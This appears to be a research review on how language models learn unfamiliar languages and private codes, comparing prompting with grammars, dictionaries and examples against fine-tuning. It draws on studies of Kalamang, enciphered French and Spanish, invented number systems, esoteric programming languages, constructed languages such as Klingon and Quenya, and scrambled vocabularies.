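| The whole book, word list and 400 more pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
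| Five similar sentence pairs for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Adding 81,000 words of explanation to the examples made no real difference when the model translated into English, but it raised the score by 3.6 points when the model translated into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues put the gain into Kalamang at only 0.7 points, because they compared the whole book with a tidier version of the examples that has a word-by-word gloss for each sentence. They attribute the remaining gain to vocabulary. The explanations also contain Kalamang words, and across the prompts the score rose with the share of the test's distinct words that appeared in the prompt. This fits the table, where a plain word list did better than explanations nine times as long. However, a trend across about a dozen prompts can't rule out a small benefit from the explanations.

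The pattern was similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the model already knew to some extent. The model's score for translating into Guarani fell from 26.6 to 22.2 with the whole grammar book in the prompt, but only to 25.8 with just the book's examples.

Most surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that Gemini wrote better Kalamang with prompts averaging about 800 words than with the whole book. To build each prompt, the researchers looked up the five sentence pairs that best matched each word in the sentence being translated. So a model may need very little material to translate one particular sentence, although the researchers needed the book's full set of pairs to choose from.

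Grammar helped a little with tasks that are about grammar. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell original Kalamang sentences from copies with the words out of order, and to label the parts of words. The best overall results came from combining the book's examples with a standard list of grammatical features, such as whether the verb comes before the object. Gemini labelled 46.1% of word parts correctly with this combination, 45.4% with the examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book. The differences are small, but this is another case where a model got somewhat better at recognizing correct sentences without getting better at translating.

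Gemini 1.5 Flash is more than two years old, so its scores are weak evidence of what a model of late 2026 could do with the same book. More recently, *Cartridges* and *SIEVE* (2026) have instead used the benchmark's Kalamang materials to test methods for storing a long document outside the prompt. A high score from a new model would also be hard to interpret, since the test has only 50 short sentences in each direction. The grammar and dictionary are public, and a model that has trained on them is no longer learning Kalamang from the prompt.

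### Disguised French and Latin

Researchers can avoid this problem by disguising a language they know well. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) enciphered French and Latin by replacing each letter with another letter or a pair of letters. For half of the French items, they also reversed the letters in each sentence, which turns suffixes into prefixes, and rewrote the grammar to match. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own key.

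They wanted to know whether explanations help, so every prompt gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the dictionary entries for all the words it needed. Some prompts added the relevant pages of a grammar. Others added only the translated examples from those pages. To write "the corals", for instance, the model would find a disguised form of *corail* in the dictionary and need the rule that makes it *coraux*. These are the percentages of answers that were exactly right when the model wrote in the disguised language after reasoning step by step:

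| What the model had to write | Dictionary only | With examples | With grammar pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun ("the corals") | 0 | 15 | 66 |
| Plural noun with a masculine adjective ("the new games") | 0 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Plural noun with a feminine adjective ("the pretty houses") | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verb form ("we would choose") | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Verb form and plural noun ("she was admiring the corals") | 0 | 0 | 8 |

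The explanations clearly helped with the simplest rules, but they stopped helping almost as soon as the model had to combine rules. "The pretty houses" is harder than "the new games" because French dictionaries list adjectives in the masculine, so the model has to form the feminine before it can form the plural. With that extra step, accuracy fell from 31% to 3%. The model got at most 3% right on everything more complicated than the phrases in the table.

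Translating into English was easier. The model got every plural noun right with the grammar pages, compared with 68% with only the examples.

Differences between the two tests probably explain most of the apparent disagreement between Marmonier and colleagues and the Kalamang result. Gemini had to find the useful sentences in a whole book, while GPT-4o mini received only the few pages about the rule in question. GPT-4o mini also had every word it needed, so it only had to learn the grammar. In the French test, a wrong plural ending makes the whole answer wrong, while on chrF++ it lowers the score by a few points.

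Marmonier and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 5,100 prompts built on disguised French, most of them with worked reasoning. With the grammar pages in the prompt, its average accuracy at writing disguised French under new keys rose from 13% to 88%. Its accuracy stayed below 1% on disguised Latin, which it had not been trained on. The small transformer that learned Vigenère keywords of one length also had trouble with other lengths.

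### Adding materials one at a time

Bafna and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, and ordinary texts instead of phrases built around a rule. For each text in one of their ten scrambled languages, they first put dictionary entries for its words in the prompt. They then added three similar texts with translations, dictionary entries for the base forms of inflected words, labels for features such as tense and number, and finally the notes on word order.

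Translations into English improved as materials were added to the prompt, and the full set did best. The researchers also read samples of the output to see what each addition did. The translated examples helped most when they shared a phrase or a topic with the new text. In one case, a wrong dictionary match led the model to translate a sentence about sharing a loaf of bread as one about friends who "summon you to their homes for cotton". With food-related examples in the prompt, the error disappeared. Base forms helped the model find words that the dictionary listed in another form. The notes on word order worked for short phrases, but the model lost track of them in longer sentences.

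The researchers picked the three examples in these short prompts from a pool of 300 that came from the same collection as the test texts, and they describe this as a best case. A model with three random examples would probably have done worse.

The materials helped much less when GPT-5.1 had to write in the new language. On the two measures of meaning, its translations were hardly better than those of a program that replaces each English word with the first dictionary match. On the strict error count, only 1% of them scored above the worst possible mark, compared with 11.9% of the translations into English. For example, the model translated "in other words" as the disguised equivalent of *dedans autre mots*, ungrammatical French for "inside other words".

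Word meanings are often enough for reading, because the model can arrange them into sensible English. Writing also requires knowing word forms and word order, and the prompt contains too little information about them. Bafna and colleagues added verb tables for five of the languages. The model got more verb endings right, but not consistently enough to raise the scores.

Translating through a related language did improve the word order. The researchers first translated the English into, say, French, and then asked the model to translate the French into disguised Spanish. They compared 50 pairs of translations in each of three languages, and the two-step translations were better in all three. French and Spanish have similar word order, so the model had less grammar to learn. By the same logic, a private language with English grammar should be easier for a model to write than one with an unfamiliar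 grammar, even if the two dictionaries are equally long.

### What a fuller dictionary adds

Many of GPT-5.1's mistakes came from gaps in the dictionary. "Quickly dispersed" became "escalated quickly" because a word was missing, and "parasocial relationships" became "paranoid relationships" because the lookup software returned the entry with the closest spelling.

To see how much a better dictionary would help, Bafna and colleagues looked up each word separately in Google Translate, which covers nearly every form of every word in these languages. Translations into English generally improved. Disguised German gained more than 10 points on xCOMET, a metric that uses a neural network trained on human judgements to rate translations. Some of that gain came from grammar rather than vocabulary, because Google Translate tends to translate plurals as plurals. Translations out of English stayed poor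 and were often nonsense.

Jeong and colleagues ran a simpler version of this experiment with real invented languages. For every word in a sentence, they gave the model the dictionary entry with the closest spelling, and the model translated the sentence into English. These are the average gains in chrF++ from having the entries:

| Model | A priori languages | A posteriori languages |
|---|---|---|
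| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8.2 | 6.2 |

A dictionary helps less with a language like Interlingua, because the models can already guess many of the words. But the difference between the two kinds of language is modest for OLMo-2, and the average for a priori languages is based on only five. Two of those are Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya, which have enough fans that a model may know some of the words.

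The dictionary also left most of the gap between a priori and a posteriori languages. Without it, the ten open models that Jeong and colleagues tested averaged 14.5 when translating a priori languages into English and 35.2 when translating a posteriori ones, a gap of 20.7 points. With it, Qwen's scores rose 4.7 points more on a priori languages than on a posteriori ones, which is less than a quarter of that gap. This may be partly because the closest spelling is sometimes the wrong word, as "paranoid" was. Training the same model on translated sentences helped far more than putting dictionary entries in its prompt.

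### Would the disguise still work?

A disguised language tests language learning only if the model can't remove the disguise. GPT-5.1 couldn't do this, even with step-by-step instructions. But the prompts contain more clues than ciphertext alone, and one of the examples Bafna and colleagues published is solvable by hand.

The prompt describes the invented language, Serra, as a newly discovered Romance language. Its dictionary entries include these three:

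| Serra | English meanings in the prompt |
|---|---|
| ñi | my |
| golñífó | brother, sibling |
| difó | came, wine |

The third entry shows that the encoded words are Spanish, one of the few languages that use the same word, *vino*, for both "came" and "wine". The Spanish for "brother" is *hermano*, which has seven different letters, like *golñífó*. Matching them gives seven letters of the key, including ñ for *m*, f for *n* and ó for *o*. "My" in Spanish is *mi*, so *ñi* confirms the ñ and shows that *i* stands for itself. *Difó* must then end in *-ino*, which fits *vino* and adds d for *v*. These three dictionary entries reveal nine letters, and the prompt contains dozens more words.

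The models that solved historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026 had no such dictionary. If a model of that generation were given the same prompt, told to decipher the text first and allowed to work for a while, the researchers' check would probably fail. The result is less certain if the prompt only asked for a translation. The model might never treat the text as a cipher, or it might find the coincidence about wine while reasoning and translate from Spanish.

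Bafna and colleagues accept that a model with suitable training, instructions and enough data might decipher their languages. Marmonier and colleagues checked that GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro couldn't see through the disguise in theirs, but they don't guarantee that later models will also fail. Their test should be somewhat harder to break, because every item has its own key and contains at most one sentence to translate.

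A high score on a disguised language is weaker evidence of learning from the prompt than it was a year ago. Anyone who runs these tests on a new model should repeat the deciphering check and give the model enough time to work. Another option is to include an a priori language such as Kotava. A model that does well on disguised Spanish but badly on Kotava, with similar materials for both, may be deciphering the Spanish.

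### Rules from a few dozen examples

All of these experiments gave the model a dictionary or a grammar. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) tested whether a model could work out a small system from examples alone. They invented six ways of naming the numbers from 1 to 999,999. For each system, they gave a model about 45 numbers with their names: every number from 1 to 30, the other multiples of ten up to 100, and a few larger numbers such as 101, 200 and 20,000. The model then had to name 500 numbers it hadn't seen.

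Take 163,080, which is 163 × 1,000 + 80. In the system called Ferulian, the words it needs are:

| Word | Value |
|---|---|
| eti | 1 |
| vido | 3 |
| chelfti | 60 |
| telfti | 80 |
| molot | 100 |
| kero | 1,000 |

The examples contain all six words of the answer but no number between 60 and 70. The names for 21 to 29 show that the unit follows the ten, so 63 should be *chelfti vido*. The name for 101 shows that smaller numbers follow the hundred, so 163 is *eti molot chelfti vido*. The names for 20,000 and 10,001 show that the number of thousands comes before *kero* and the remainder after it. The answer is therefore *eti molot chelfti vido kero telfti*.

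Li and Sproat tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026. Each model used two methods, reasoning about the examples and writing a program that produces the number names. Sonnet's programs got almost no numbers completely right, and when it reasoned, it did very badly on three of the six systems. Opus made no mistakes on four systems and some on the other two, Lurefian and Archilurefian.

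Those two systems put the number of thousands after the word for thousand, as Igbo does, so 2,000 is "thousand two", with the exception of 1,000, which is "one thousand". Opus therefore began its Lurefian name for 163,080 with *kero*, the word for thousand, and wrote *kero eti molot chelfti vido telfti*. The answer key put *kero* after 163. Li and Sproat traced the disagreement to a bug in their program, which had applied the exception to every number of thousands that begins with the digit 1. They had also accidentally left three large numbers out of the examples for these systems. They conclude that Opus's answers were the natural ones and that it did the task perfectly.

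That verdict on Opus is fair, but the bug also created an accidental experiment. Opus was shown examples of a rule that, as far as Li and Sproat know, no human language has, and it inferred a more natural one. The examples may even have contained a clue, since they included 10,000, where the number of thousands also begins with a 1. About 45 examples were enough because Opus had already learned how number systems tend to work and only had to identify which kind this was. A private code with rules that no language follows would probably take more examples to teach, even if its rules were just as short.

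The digits also gave the model an unusual amount of help because they showed exactly what each name meant, whereas a learner given a translated sentence has to work out which word means what. The improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8 is only partly due to eight months of progress, because Opus is the larger and more expensive line of models.

### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on five very rare programming languages and found that examples in the prompt barely improved their results. Programmers invented these languages as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, a program in Shakespeare reads like a play, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Each prompt contained the language's documentation and one of 80 programming problems, and some prompts added three solved examples. The best models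 solved all 80 problems in Python.

In the rare languages, five models including GPT-5.4 made 2,000 attempts with the documentation alone and solved 26 problems. With the three examples, they solved 31. Sharma and Chopra found no significant difference (p = 0.505). They report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, although their table of scores gives about 0.3. In the abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* for the machine-learning conference ICLR, they conclude that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model already knows and don't lead to genuine learning.

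The experiment is too weak to support such a broad conclusion. The models had the full documentation either way, so the test measures only what three easy examples add to it. No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four levels, with or without the examples, and when scores are this close to zero, a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Given 45 examples and no documentation, Opus 4.8 learned number systems that it can't have known beforehand.

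Examples have helped with other rare programming languages. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) included Pyth, a condensed relative of Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8% because the models could draw on their knowledge of Python. Pyth is a bit like an a posteriori language in this respect.

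Models scored much higher a few months later, when Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let them work as agents on the same problems in four of the five languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, an agent could save files, run its programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. GPT-5.4 had earlier solved about 3% in these four languages with documentation and three examples, and about 5% when it could revise its program up to five times.

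GPT-5.4 needed a different way of working. Its earlier failures can't mean that it was unable to learn these languages, since it was the same model throughout. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, a language laid out on a two-dimensional grid, the best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters directly and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 out of 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

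Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the method to weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of it. When they supplied Python code for the basic building blocks, Sonnet solved 64. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. Like Gemini with the Kalamang grammar, Sonnet benefited much more from material it could use directly than from an explanation.

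A model can learn an invented programming language from fewer examples written by other people if it has an interpreter, the software that runs a program and reports the result. Each test run gives the model a new example, and it can choose the test it expects to learn the most from. Someone who comes across a few pages in a private language can't get new examples unless a speaker is willing to answer questions.

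These programming languages are also rare but not private. GitHub has about 2,000 projects tagged Brainfuck, so the rules were very likely in GPT-5.4's training data. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) comes closer to a private code. It uses an unpublished programming language with 22 characters, and the model gets a list of valid symbols, one program with its output and 50 chances to run its own code. Nine of the first 16 models solved a sixth of the problems, which is exactly the share in the easiest of the six levels, and that level requires no knowledge of the language.

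## Learning a code by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has to store the code in the model's weights, which it does through many small changes called gradient updates. This is necessary because the fine-tuned model has no word list to consult for each sentence, unlike a model that translates Kalamang from a prompt.

To read the Klingon sentence *laDtaH be'*, "a woman is reading", the model must link each unfamiliar string to a meaning it already has, so that *be'* produces roughly the same internal state as "woman". Writing the sentence also requires rules, such as putting the subject after the verb and adding *-taH* for an action in progress. The model doesn't have to learn what women or reading are, because it learned that in pretraining.

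Jeong and colleagues stored each language in a LoRA adapter. Most of a model's layers work by multiplying their input by large tables of weights. LoRA freezes each table, W, and adds a correction to it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) gives the corrected table as

W + (α/r) × (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uᵣvᵣᵀ).

Each u and v is a list of numbers that training adjusts. Each pair responds to the pattern v in the layer's input and adds the pattern u to the layer's output. The number of pairs is r, and α sets the strength of the correction. Jeong and colleagues used 16 pairs, so for a table with 4,096 rows and columns, they trained about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

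### Eight invented languages

Eight of the languages in *ConlangBench* had more than 20,000 sentence pairs, enough for a long training run. Jeong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, separately on each language, with translation in both directions. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after 1,024 training tokens and again each time the count doubled, up to 1,048,576. The eight runs took about seven hours in total on a single Nvidia H200 chip.

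These are the chrF++ scores on test sentences. "Writing" means translating from English, and "reading" means translating into it:

| Language | Writing, untrained | After 16,384 tokens | After 131,072 | After 1,048,576 | Reading, untrained | After 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quenya | 8.6 | 11.3 | 41.5 | 68.3 | 19.6 | 74.2 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 8.9 | 22.7 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |
| Lojban | 9.0 | 8.2 | 17.1 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
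| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 26.8 | 49.6 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| Lingua Franca Nova | 30.3 | 45.9 | 55.8 | 64.2 | 53.4 | 67.2 |
| Ido | 37.5 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 59.6 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 74.3 |

The average writing score for Quenya and Klingon, the two a priori languages, was 8.3 before training. It fell as low as 5.7 and was still only 10.1 after 16,384 tokens, then rose steeply to 62.4. Reading scores followed the same pattern, going from 14.6 to 17.9 and then to 64.8. The a posteriori languages started higher and on average improved steadily, from 33.0 to 57.2 in writing and from 45.7 to 58.6 in reading. Other models showed the same two patterns.

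Lojban is officially a posteriori, but its words don't look much like those of any natural language, and its curve is similar to Klingon's. So the early advantage seems to come from words the model can recognise. Toki Pona also started low, but its writing score doubled within the first 16,384 tokens, probably because its vocabulary is so small.

Languages that start low have more room to improve, which could explain some of the difference. To check, Jeong and colleagues divided each gain by the largest gain possible. With 100 as the top score, writing scores had risen by 22% of the possible gain for Lingua Franca Nova by 16,384 tokens, and by 1% for Klingon. By the end the two percentages were close, at 49% and 53%. Starting scores therefore don't explain the plateau.

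### How many sentences that is

The Klingon collection has about 39,000 training pairs. It supplied 1,048,576 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B but fewer for a smaller model from the same family, so its total is probably very close to 1,048,576. If the model went through the collection only once, each pair averages about 27 counted tokens. At that rate, the plateau of 16,384 tokens corresponds to about 600 sentence pairs, and 131,072 tokens to about 4,900.

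Sentence length varies by language. Quenya reached the same total with at most 28,500 pairs, or at least 37 tokens per pair. Its plateau therefore lasted no more than about 450 pairs, and about 3,500 pairs were enough to raise its writing score from 8.6 to 41.5. Klingon's score was still 34.9 after nearly 10,000 pairs.

After 600 pairs, the model had barely begun to read Klingon, but a perfect learner would have got much further. If each pair has about seven English words, 600 pairs contain roughly 4,200 words. After seeing that much text, a lookup table that stores every codebook entry it sees could decode about 70% of a new text. The table has an easier task, though, because Klingon also has a grammar and its sentence pairs don't show which word means which.

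One possible reason is that the model had hardly been trained. Each update used a batch of 64 prompts, or about 860 counted tokens of Klingon, so 16,384 tokens provided only 19 updates. The models that Ghosh and colleagues trained often did best after many passes over the same strings. A model might likewise learn much more from 600 Klingon pairs if it saw them 20 times. The curves from Jeong and colleagues don't show whether this is true, because every additional update also used new sentences. A tester therefore can't safely assume that teaching a language takes at least 600 pairs.

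The rise after the plateau also looks steeper on a graph than it was, because each step along the horizontal axis doubles the data. Each added sentence helped most just after the plateau. Quenya gained 7.7 points in writing between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, while a gain of 7.5 points between 524,288 and 1,048,576 tokens took 32 times as much added text.

### A hovercraft full of eels

Jeong and colleagues followed one sentence, "My hovercraft is full of eels", through the Toki Pona training. Toki Pona has no word for "hovercraft" or "eel", so a writer has to describe them.

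| Training tokens | What the model's translation means | The Toki Pona it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | I fix "eels" | mi li pona e eels |
| 4,096 | I want an emotional house | mi li wile e tomo pilin |
| 16,384 | A day is in water of water of water | tenpo suno li lon pi telo pi telo pi telo |
| 65,536 | My house has many "eel"s | tomo mi li jo e eel mute |
| 262,144 | My water-moving house has a rope fish | tomo tawa telo mi li jo e kala linja |

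Before fine-tuning, the model already used a few correct words, but it wrote *mi li*, which is ungrammatical. At 16,384 tokens, it used real words in sentences that made no sense. By 65,536, it used a correct sentence pattern, "X *li jo e* Y" for "X has Y", though it still included the English word "eel". Descriptions came last, so the model learned this sentence pattern before it learned all the vocabulary or could express the harder ideas.

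In the reference translation, rope fish are in the water-moving house. The model's final version has nearly the same meaning, but its different wording lowers its chrF++ score. This is only one sentence, and the researchers chose it as an illustration.

### Have the words acquired meanings?

Translation scores could rise because a model has memorised common phrases. To look for links between individual words and their meanings, Jeong and colleagues took 100 dictionary entries from each language and recorded the model's internal state for each word and for its English meaning. They did this at all 32 layers. They scaled every state to the same length, so that multiplying two of them gives 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The lexical alignment score for a layer is

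S = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ·yᵢ − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ,

where xᵢ is the state for word i, yᵢ is the state for its meaning, and N is 100. The first part averages the similarity of the 100 correct pairs, and the second averages the 9,900 incorrect ones. If *be'* becomes more similar to "woman" but just as much more similar to "hovercraft" and everything else, the score stays the same.

The average score rose during training, so the model was bringing words closer to their own meanings in particular. Memorised phrases would not easily explain this. Repetition in the prompt could explain the result of the Logit Lens experiment with Llama, but it can't explain this one. However, the published average covers eight languages, six of them a posteriori, and the score doesn't show that the model uses these similarities when it translates.

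### How far the results apply to a private code

None of these languages is truly private. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash translated "A woman is reading" into perfect Klingon without any training. Qwen3.5-9B wrote *QaD nIj*, which is wrong, but it may still have known something about Klingon that made the language easier to learn. A language absent from the pretraining data could take longer.

Jeong and colleagues also trained the model on Kotava, which has far fewer fans than Klingon or Quenya. They had only about 4,300 training pairs, so the curve stops early, but until then it closely follows the average for the two more famous languages. This is some evidence that fame doesn't explain the results, although Kotava is on the web too.

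The training and test sentences came from the same collections. For Quenya and Klingon, these collections include text from the video game Minecraft, which is probably more repetitive than ordinary writing. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but a model with the same training might still do worse on a letter or a news report.

Because chrF++ doesn't measure meaning directly, the researchers checked it by translating English into each language and back. Sentences that kept more of the original wording also kept more of its meaning, as measured by BERTScore, which uses a language model (the correlation was 0.83). But both measures compared English with English, so the check gives little evidence of how well chrF++ measures the quality of the Klingon in between.

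These fine-tuned models were trained and tested only on translation. GPT-5's results in Camlang show how much harder it can be to answer questions in a new language, and no one tested the fine-tuned models on that.

### English with a scrambled vocabulary

Researchers can make a code that is certainly private by scrambling a model's vocabulary. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. If researchers swap the embeddings for "all" and "lamp", the model receives "all" as if it were "lamp". Shuffling every token's embedding encodes ordinary English with a random codebook.

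Most experiments of this kind are several years old and used small models. In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) used a fixed random table to replace the words instead of the embeddings, then fine-tuned BERT, a Google model from 2018, on the coded text. With 3,700 training examples, BERT could tell whether two coded sentences were paraphrases 78% of the time, compared with 86% in plain English. But a model can do fairly well on this task by matching words, because a paraphrase often repeats words from the original and the repeated words still match in code. A model that only counted words scored 70% in plain English. On finding the names of people, places and organisations, where individual words matter more, BERT's score fell from 95 in plain English to 72 in code. Wu, Liu and Potts didn't vary the amount of training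 data, so there is no learning curve.

A year later, in *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) shuffled the embeddings of three models, then trained the models on 15 million more tokens of English. The models still did far worse than before on standard language tests. Shuffling did as much lasting damage as replacing the embeddings with random numbers. When the researchers changed only the word order, the models mostly recovered.

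Larger models can also learn changes in word order well. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on rearranged English and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was about the same for reversed text (4.18) as for normal English (4.20). It rose by 15% and 37% for two fixed rearrangements that were more complicated, and by 92% for a random one, which had no rule to learn. This fits the arithmetic of key sizes, since a word-order rule takes very few bits to specify and a vocabulary takes many.

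The nearest thing to a learning curve for a random codebook comes from Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*. They erased the embeddings of RoBERTa, a small English model, froze the rest of the network, and relearned the embeddings from amounts of English ranging from 1,000 to 10 billion tokens. With plenty of text, the model was right nearly 80% of the time about whether one sentence follows from another. Below 10 million tokens, its accuracy dropped sharply, eventually to about 35%, close to guessing.

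The vocabulary had about 50,000 entries. By the rough formula for codebooks, a code of this size should need about 80,000 words of ciphertext. RoBERTa needed more than a hundred times as much, partly because its old embeddings were gone and it had to rebuild them instead of just matching them to the code's entries.

Practice at relearning a vocabulary helped a good deal. Chen and colleagues pretrained a second model and erased its embeddings after every 1,000 updates, so it had to keep learning them again. They then gave both models 5 million tokens of each of several new languages. On the same kind of test, the second model averaged 62.7% and the ordinary one 53.3%. Like the small transformer trained on thousands of substitution keys, the second model had learned something about how to learn a new code.

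A model may need much more text to fully match its original performance. In *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024), researchers changed how a 1.5-billion-parameter model splits text into tokens. One version still lagged well behind at programming after 5 billion tokens of further training but had caught up after 50 billion.

### Paired sentences and coded text alone

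Qwen3.5-9B learned to translate Klingon from about a million counted tokens, while RoBERTa barely relearned English from several million. Qwen is much larger and newer, and the tests were different. Qwen also had translations to learn from, whereas RoBERTa had to learn what the words meant from coded text alone.

Training on coded text alone can teach a model the code as a separate language, without connecting it to English. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on two copies of English that shared no tokens. They added invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and measured how much reading a fact in one copy helped the model answer questions about it in the other. A score of 100% would mean it helped as much as reading the fact in the same copy. The scores were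 −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion, both effectively zero.

The models had learned both copies well, and the two sets of embeddings had similar shapes, but the embeddings of matching words didn't line up. When the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of its embedding, the score jumped to 82.7%. A model could therefore become good at predicting text in a private code without connecting it to anything it knows in English. A tester who asks in English about something the model has read only in code might find nothing.

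Fine-tuning differs from this experiment because the model already knows English when it starts learning the code. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) came closer to fine-tuning by training a small model on one copy of English and then only on the other. The first copy didn't help. The model did as well on the second copy as a new model would have done with about half as much text. They suspect that a lower learning rate in the second half of training partly caused this. When they instead mixed the copies throughout training, with 90% of the text in one and 10% in the other, each token of the rarer copy was worth about two. A small amount of coded text may therefore teach the model more if it is mixed with plenty of ordinary English.

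### Ciphers themselves

There is very little direct evidence on ciphers. None of these studies fine-tuned a current model on a single random letter substitution and tested it as the number of examples grew. Marmonier and colleagues changed the key with every item, so their fine-tuning taught the model to use a grammar rather than to remember a key.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Pretraining on Encrypted Synthetic Data for Privacy-Preserving LLMs*, used real encryption. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 10 to 30 million tokens of text in which names and other personal details were encrypted. The models learned to answer questions about the encrypted people. But the rest of the text was readable and each name always had the same coded form, so the models could treat that form as an odd new name and never had to decrypt anything.

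The results for Quenya and Klingon are currently the best guide to how much paired text it takes to fine-tune a model on a private language. They suggest that a moderate score takes thousands of sentence pairs. A letter substitution could take fewer because its key is short, or more because the model also has to know how each token is spelled.

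## Fine-tuning and prompting compared on the same data

The results so far can't show whether prompting or fine-tuning needs less data. Llama's prompt contained up to 50 coded reviews, while Qwen was fine-tuned on thousands of Klingon sentence pairs. The models, codes and scoring methods all differed. A direct comparison has to teach one model the same code by both methods.

### What a fair comparison needs

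Researchers have compared fine-tuning and prompting many times and reached opposite conclusions. In 2023, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes. Ghosh and colleagues found other faults in the studies that followed and designed their own experiment to avoid them.

The task has to be new to the model for the comparison to measure learning. Ghosh and colleagues also ran their comparison on MNLI, a public dataset from 2018 that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen-2.5-7B, released in 2024, did much better than the other models with both fine-tuning and prompting. It may have seen the dataset in pretraining, in which case its score is weak evidence of learning.

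A fair comparison also gives both methods the same examples and their best settings. Some studies that favoured prompting fine-tuned for only one pass over the examples. Ghosh and colleagues tried up to 50 passes for fine-tuning and up to 16 copies of the examples in the prompt, and kept the best result for each. They didn't search for the best learning rate, so fine-tuning might do a little better still. But someone with only eight examples of a code would find it hard to tell how many passes worked best.

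Finally, comparing fine-tuning with prompting requires a score that means the same thing for both, such as AUC, which only compares strings that the same model scored in the same way. Raw probability doesn't meet this requirement because a fine-tuned model may simply give digits a higher probability everywhere, including in faulty strings.

With the same data, fine-tuning takes more computation during training, while a prompted model has to process the examples every time someone uses it.

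### Strings from a grammar

This is a small piece of the grammar behind the digit strings that Ghosh and colleagues used, with simpler names for the symbols:

| Symbol | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Y X Z | X Y Z |
| X | 3 1 | 1 2 3 |
| Y | 6 5 | 6 4 5 |
| Z | 8 7 | 9 8 7 |

Each option has a probability of one half. Choosing Y X Z for the block, then 6 4 5, 3 1 and 8 7, gives the first of these strings:

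- Valid: 6 4 5 3 1 8 7
- Invalid: 6 4 5 3 2 8 7

The second string differs by one digit and breaks the rules, because X can't become 3 2. Some edits produce another valid string, such as deleting the 4 to get 6 5 3 1 8 7, so the researchers checked every edited string with a parser.

This piece of the grammar produces only 16 strings. The full grammar has three kinds of block, joins five or eight of them into each string, and can produce about 34 billion strings, so memorising the examples helps little with new ones. On average, six or seven strings are enough to show every rule, although a learner couldn't be sure it had seen them all.

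The models needed far more than that. All 18, which ranged from 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, exceeded an AUC of 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. At about 50 tokens each, 512 strings contain roughly 25,000 tokens of distinct text.

Prompting gave much more varied results. With up to 32 strings, the most that fitted into every model's prompt, the average AUC for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.99, which came from 512 strings, 16 times as much data. But fine-tuning also did better in most models when the number of strings was the same, and its lead grew as the number rose. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

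Longer prompts would probably not have closed the gap. Ghosh and colleagues compared how well models predicted new strings with how well they predicted strings already in the prompt, which is roughly the best they could do. In most model families the two became equal as the prompt grew, so more examples would not have helped. Llama-2 and Opt models reached their maximum prompt length before this happened. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, predictions got worse near the maximum prompt length.

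Prompting did worst with rare tokens. The researchers also tried a second grammar, in which a digit in the middle of the string determines the last digit (a 5 requires a final 1, and a 6 requires a final 2). Switching grammars affected the scores less than switching tokens did. Letter-substituted text may cause a milder version of the rare-token problem, because its fragments are often ordinary tokens in unusual combinations.

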